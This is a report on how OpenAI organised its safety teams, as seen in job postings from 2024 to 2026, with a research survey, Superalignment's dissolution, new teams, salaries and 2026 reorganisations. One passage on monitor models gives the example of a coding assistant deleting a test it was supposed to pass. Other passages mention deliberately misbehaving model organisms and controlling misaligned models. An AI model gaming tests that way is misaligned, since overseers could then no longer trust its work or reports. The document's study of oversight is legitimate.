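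Suppose an update doubles the number of flags overnight. The engineers would restore the previous version, look for the cause, and send the wrongly flagged conversations to the researchers and policy staff. OpenAI seems to have had some loop like this in mind when it mentioned a "data flywheel for continued safety improvement" in its May 2024 update. A data flywheel is a cycle in which the use of a product generates data that improves the product.

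### Where the jobs overlapped

The division of work was least clear in moderation. Human-AI Interaction was to develop the moderation categories and help create zero-shot classifiers. Safety Reasoning Research was to improve the moderation model, and OpenAI wanted the team's engineer to build the pipeline for training and deploying it. Software engineers, in Applied AI or Safety Systems depending on the date, were to build moderation infrastructure. The simplest reading is that the researchers produced the model and the engineers kept it running, but the researchers were also responsible for deployment. OpenAI also expected Safety Reasoning staff to revise content policies with "policy researchers" but did not identify their team, which may have been Human-AI Interaction or another part of the company.

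Several teams were also expected to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. Safety Reasoning Research was to red-team the harm prevention systems, and OpenAI asked its Model Safety researchers to carry out safety audits of "models and systems". Another team ran red-teaming with outside experts, according to OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Trustworthy AI* job listing, which Rise dates to July 11, 2024. That team wanted an engineer to turn the findings into repeatable tests, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4o.

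Some duplication is useful because different attackers find different weaknesses. The teams could still disagree about what counts as a failure. If a user tricks the chatbot into writing poisoning instructions and a filter blocks the instructions before the user sees them, the chatbot's training has failed but the system has worked. Someone then has to decide whether to retrain the chatbot or rely on the filter.

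Launches also had several coordinators. In March 2024, OpenAI wanted the policy manager to lead safety priorities for new models. By August, it also wanted the technical program manager to keep tables of risks and make sure that someone had dealt with each one. The product manager in the undated advertisement may have shared this work. Perhaps policy staff did it until the group could hire specialists. But job descriptions are often broad, and the three people may have had quite different roles in practice.

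The wording overlaps most closely on values. OpenAI asked Human-AI Interaction to define "evaluation criteria" for models' ability to reason about "safety, values, and questions of cultural norms". It asked Safety Reasoning Research, in almost the same words, to improve that ability. Separating these jobs makes sense because researchers who set their own test may end up choosing one that their model passes.

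The separation also gives whoever sets the test a great deal of influence. OpenAI wanted models to reason "accurately" about values, and a test of accuracy needs correct answers. Medical evidence can establish what dose is dangerous, but not whether an adult who asks is entitled to know, and people in different countries will disagree about that. Under OpenAI's division of work, Human-AI Interaction's criteria would determine which answer counted as accurate. OpenAI provided for outside opinion through user feedback in one version of the Human-AI Interaction posting and "democratic input" in its undated version of the Safety Reasoning posting, but it didn't explain in either what would happen when the public and the policy staff disagreed.

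## What do the postings show about priorities, and what had changed by 2026?

OpenAI's 2024 postings for Safety Systems were mostly about stopping people from misusing its products and getting its models to follow written policies. They rarely mentioned misalignment or catastrophic risk, but both were prominent in the group's postings by 2026. In between, OpenAI closed its Superalignment team and placed the job of running Preparedness inside Safety Systems.

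### Reading priorities from the 2024 text

In its job posting for Safety Reasoning Research, OpenAI called multimodal moderation and "ensuring digital safety" high-priority goals, which was the closest it came to ranking its concerns in 2024. Most of the other duties it listed that year also involved abuse, policy enforcement or attacks on models.

This fits how OpenAI divided the work. It had given misalignment to the Superalignment team and catastrophic risk to the Preparedness team, so it would probably have left both out of Safety Systems postings even if they had been its greatest worries. The postings are therefore good evidence of what OpenAI wanted from Safety Systems, but not of what the company as a whole cared about most.

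The duties listed in the Safety Engineering posting were about current models. OpenAI also said there that the group's solutions were for "our most advanced models and future AGI", but this was stock text, since the same phrase is in a software engineering advertisement that OpenAI was using in March 2026.

RLHF is a better counterexample, because researchers first developed it as a safety technique and OpenAI asked applicants to both research units for expertise in it. Someone hired to make ChatGPT follow a policy might also have learned something useful about misalignment, even though OpenAI didn't advertise the job that way.

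Advertisements also reflect vacancies. If a company has 40 people working on misalignment and none of them leave, while a moderation team of five needs to double, all its advertisements will be for moderation. Advertisements don't show departures. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of about 30 people working on AGI safety were left by that August. This is one former employee's estimate, and it isn't specific to Safety Systems.

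### What the companies published

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) provides a partial check, because it covers what companies published rather than whom they wanted to hire. From the papers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released between January 2022 and July 2024, it selects the 80 relevant to preventing large-scale misuse or accidents. It puts each in the category that fits it best.

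Thirty-one papers were about making better use of human feedback, including RLHF. Another 19 were on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), 10 on robustness and 9 on safety evaluations. Only one was about "model organisms" of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately build to misbehave so they can study the problem. None was about controlling a model that might already be misaligned.

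The Safety Systems postings also emphasize human feedback and robustness, so the two kinds of evidence roughly agree. Delaney and colleagues argue that companies have commercial reasons to work on both, because training on feedback makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to embarrass its maker, and robustness lets a company sell its models for higher-stakes uses. They expected model organisms to stay neglected, partly because evidence of deceptive models could lead to regulation or legal liability.

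The survey is a weak check on OpenAI because most of its results pool the three companies. Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers (elsewhere they give the total as 19), which leaves at most seven for OpenAI and Google DeepMind together. The survey also leaves out anything the companies kept private and work on reducing risks from models already in use, which was much of what Safety Systems did. Robustness research is especially likely to stay private because publishing it can help attackers. The survey also counts papers by company, so it can't separate Safety Systems' research from Superalignment's.

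### The end of Superalignment

OpenAI ended its three-way division of safety work about two months after the March 2024 postings. Sutskever and Leike left in May, and OpenAI said it would integrate Superalignment's work more deeply into its research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and said OpenAI had put too little computing power into learning how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

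Altman replied that Leike was right that there was "a lot more to do". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then published a longer post, in which he and Altman said the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. The postings contain no information about computing power, so they can't be used to settle this dispute.

Leike wanted more effort on monitoring and adversarial robustness as well as on superalignment, according to a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'*. So he wasn't simply arguing that long-term research should come before the kind of work Safety Systems did.

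That essay nevertheless said OpenAI had probably made a healthy move. It argued that a separate safety team tends to become an internal watchdog that engineers resent and managers discount. Before the Challenger and Columbia space shuttle disasters, safety staff raised the problems that led to the crashes but were ignored. A separate team can also become preoccupied with compliance and miss larger dangers, as the essay argued happened before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

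One reader objected that Superalignment was a research project and not a watchdog, which the author had partly conceded in the essay. This is a good objection. Safety Systems already worked the way the author recommended, with researchers contributing to core model training and engineers working on ChatGPT, but research on systems that don't exist yet has no product team to join and is easy to postpone when a launch is close. The shuttle disasters are also ambiguous evidence, because managers might still not have listened if the safety staff had been moved into engineering teams. Axios reported at the time that critics of such mergers saw a dedicated team as the best way to secure resources and a say in decisions.

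Safety Systems didn't inherit all of Superalignment's work, at least at first. When OpenAI's board formed a safety committee later that month, the company listed John Schulman, its Head of Alignment Science, alongside Weng and Madry.

### What became of the four units

The links between the 2024 units and later teams are inferences from shared wording, because OpenAI doesn't explain them in its postings.

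The link is strongest for Human-AI Interaction, whose sentence about designing policy "with models and for models" also appears in the Model Policy postings. In an older, undated Model Policy posting, OpenAI still listed misinformation and health as focus areas, so the name seems to have changed before the priorities did. In a newer one, OpenAI listed catastrophic risk, mental health, teen safety and multimodal safety instead, and dropped values and cultural norms from the subjects models should be able to reason about, leaving only safety.

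The newer job is for a specialist in chemical and biological risk, which OpenAI had assigned to Preparedness in 2023. The person hired would decide, for example, how to distinguish legitimate pathogen research from dangerous help. The newer posting no longer asks the policy manager to lead safety priorities for launches, but a posting for a generalist might still include that duty.

Several of Safety Reasoning Research's tasks reappear in OpenAI's *Researcher, Safety Oversight* posting, including red-teaming pipelines and research on how models reason about human values. The 2024 posting described moderation models that detected abuse, while the new one describes "AI monitor models" that detect "misuse and misalignment". Detecting misalignment is harder than moderation because the monitor has to assess another model's actions, for example whether a coding assistant has deleted a test it was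 supposed to pass.

OpenAI also added scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI whose work people can't easily evaluate, which is close to what Superalignment was for. The succession is less certain here than for Model Policy, because the Safety Oversight team's description repeats much of the wording of Model Safety Research's. The new team may have drawn on both units. One of Safety Reasoning's possible projects, developing policy with democratic input, resembles part of OpenAI's *Researcher, Trustworthy AI* role, which includes finding ways for the public to influence models' values.

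The description of Model Safety Research changed least. In the Robustness & Safety Training posting, OpenAI kept the unit's aims without adding misalignment, replaced the unit's name with "We", and offered the job in London as well as San Francisco. Either the unit's work had stayed much the same or OpenAI had not updated the description. Safety Engineering was the only one of the four names OpenAI still used in its 2026 postings.

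### Newer teams and their pay

OpenAI also advertised for three teams with no clear predecessor among the four units:

- Misalignment Research was to build realistic demonstrations of how misaligned AI could cause harm and turn them into repeatable tests. In OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, the stated aims include reducing "existential AI risk".
- Pretraining Safety was to detect unsafe behaviour early in a model's training and design models that are easier to control, according to OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety*.
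- Agent Safety was to train and oversee AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* describes using real failures as training material.

The demonstrations planned for Misalignment Research resemble the model organisms that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect. OpenAI at least wanted to hire people for this work, regardless of what it later published.

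The postings give these base salaries:

| Job | Base salary | Experience wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Oversight | $380,000–$500,000 | 4+ years in AI safety and 4+ in research engineering |
| Robustness & Safety Training | $380,000–$500,000 | 4+ years in AI safety |
| Agent Safety | $380,000–$500,000 | Strong technical work; no safety background needed |
| Trustworthy AI | From $380,000 | 3+ years in research |
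| Misalignment Research | $295,000–$445,000 | 4+ years in red-teaming, security or a related field |
| Pretraining Safety | $295,000–$445,000 | Work on pretraining; no set number of years |
| Model Policy | $207,000–$295,000 | Expertise in chemistry, biology or a related field |

These pay differences don't reliably show how OpenAI ranked its priorities. Agent Safety pays more than Misalignment Research, although OpenAI asked its applicants for less safety experience and both teams work on misaligned behaviour. The postings are undated, so the lower bands may be older. Model Policy probably pays less because AI companies compete harder for machine learning researchers than for policy specialists. All seven jobs also include equity of unstated value, which could be worth more than the salary.

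### The reorganisation of 2026

The boundaries between OpenAI's safety teams were shifting before 2026. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described its "safety and alignment research teams" together, in the same words about safety, robustness and reliability that it had used for Safety Systems in job postings. That December, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), it advertised for a new head of Preparedness, who would work in Safety Systems.

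During the 2026 trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI, OpenAI board member Zico Kolter described Safety Systems, Preparedness, alignment and Model Policy as different groups, according to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. Safety Systems worked on guardrails and evaluations, while Model Policy developed the model spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. However, OpenAI's postings put Model Policy inside Safety Systems, so Kolter may have been listing kinds of work rather than reporting lines. His figure of about 200 people working on safety covers the whole company and isn't broken down by unit. It can't be compared with Kokotajlo's estimate, which covered only people working on AGI safety.

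In July 2026, OpenAI put safety and research under one executive. Maxwell Zeff reported in Wired that Heidecke, head of Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain would be interim head of Safety Systems. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate. He said publicly that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead.

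Chen applied the 2024 argument for integration to Safety Systems itself. Integration could bring safety staff into decisions while there is still time to change a model. It also makes the same executive responsible for both research progress and safety concerns when the two conflict.

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, according to an update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). A spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". TNW says nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams had taken over these subjects. The disagreement is largely about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February,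 now worked on the implications of self-improving AI.

It matters more who can compare the different risks and say that a model is too dangerous to release. TNW saw some benefit in having risk specialists work beside the engineers, but warned that no single team now had a full view of the risks. OpenAI slowed down its next model in early August because of the model's cyber capabilities, so someone there could still delay a model over its risks. The company didn't say who made the decision.

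The Safety Advisory Group might be expected to provide the overall view, because an OpenAI spokesperson had earlier told the newsletter Obsolete that the company had brought "all governance" of safety under that committee. But Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the group at the time of the Obsolete report, left OpenAI in July 2026. The company's head of ethics and its chief futurist also left that summer.

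David Robinson, who had led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, also quit in the autumn and published an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Both Robinson and Chen saw the pace of releases as a problem. Chen's answer was to bring safety staff into model development earlier, but Robinson blamed the company's culture, which new reporting lines may not change.

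By November 2026, OpenAI was presenting misuse and misalignment as risks to manage together, whereas Madry had put them at opposite ends of his spectrum three years earlier. In its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, the section on releasing models to the public is about protecting against "misuse and misalignment at scale".
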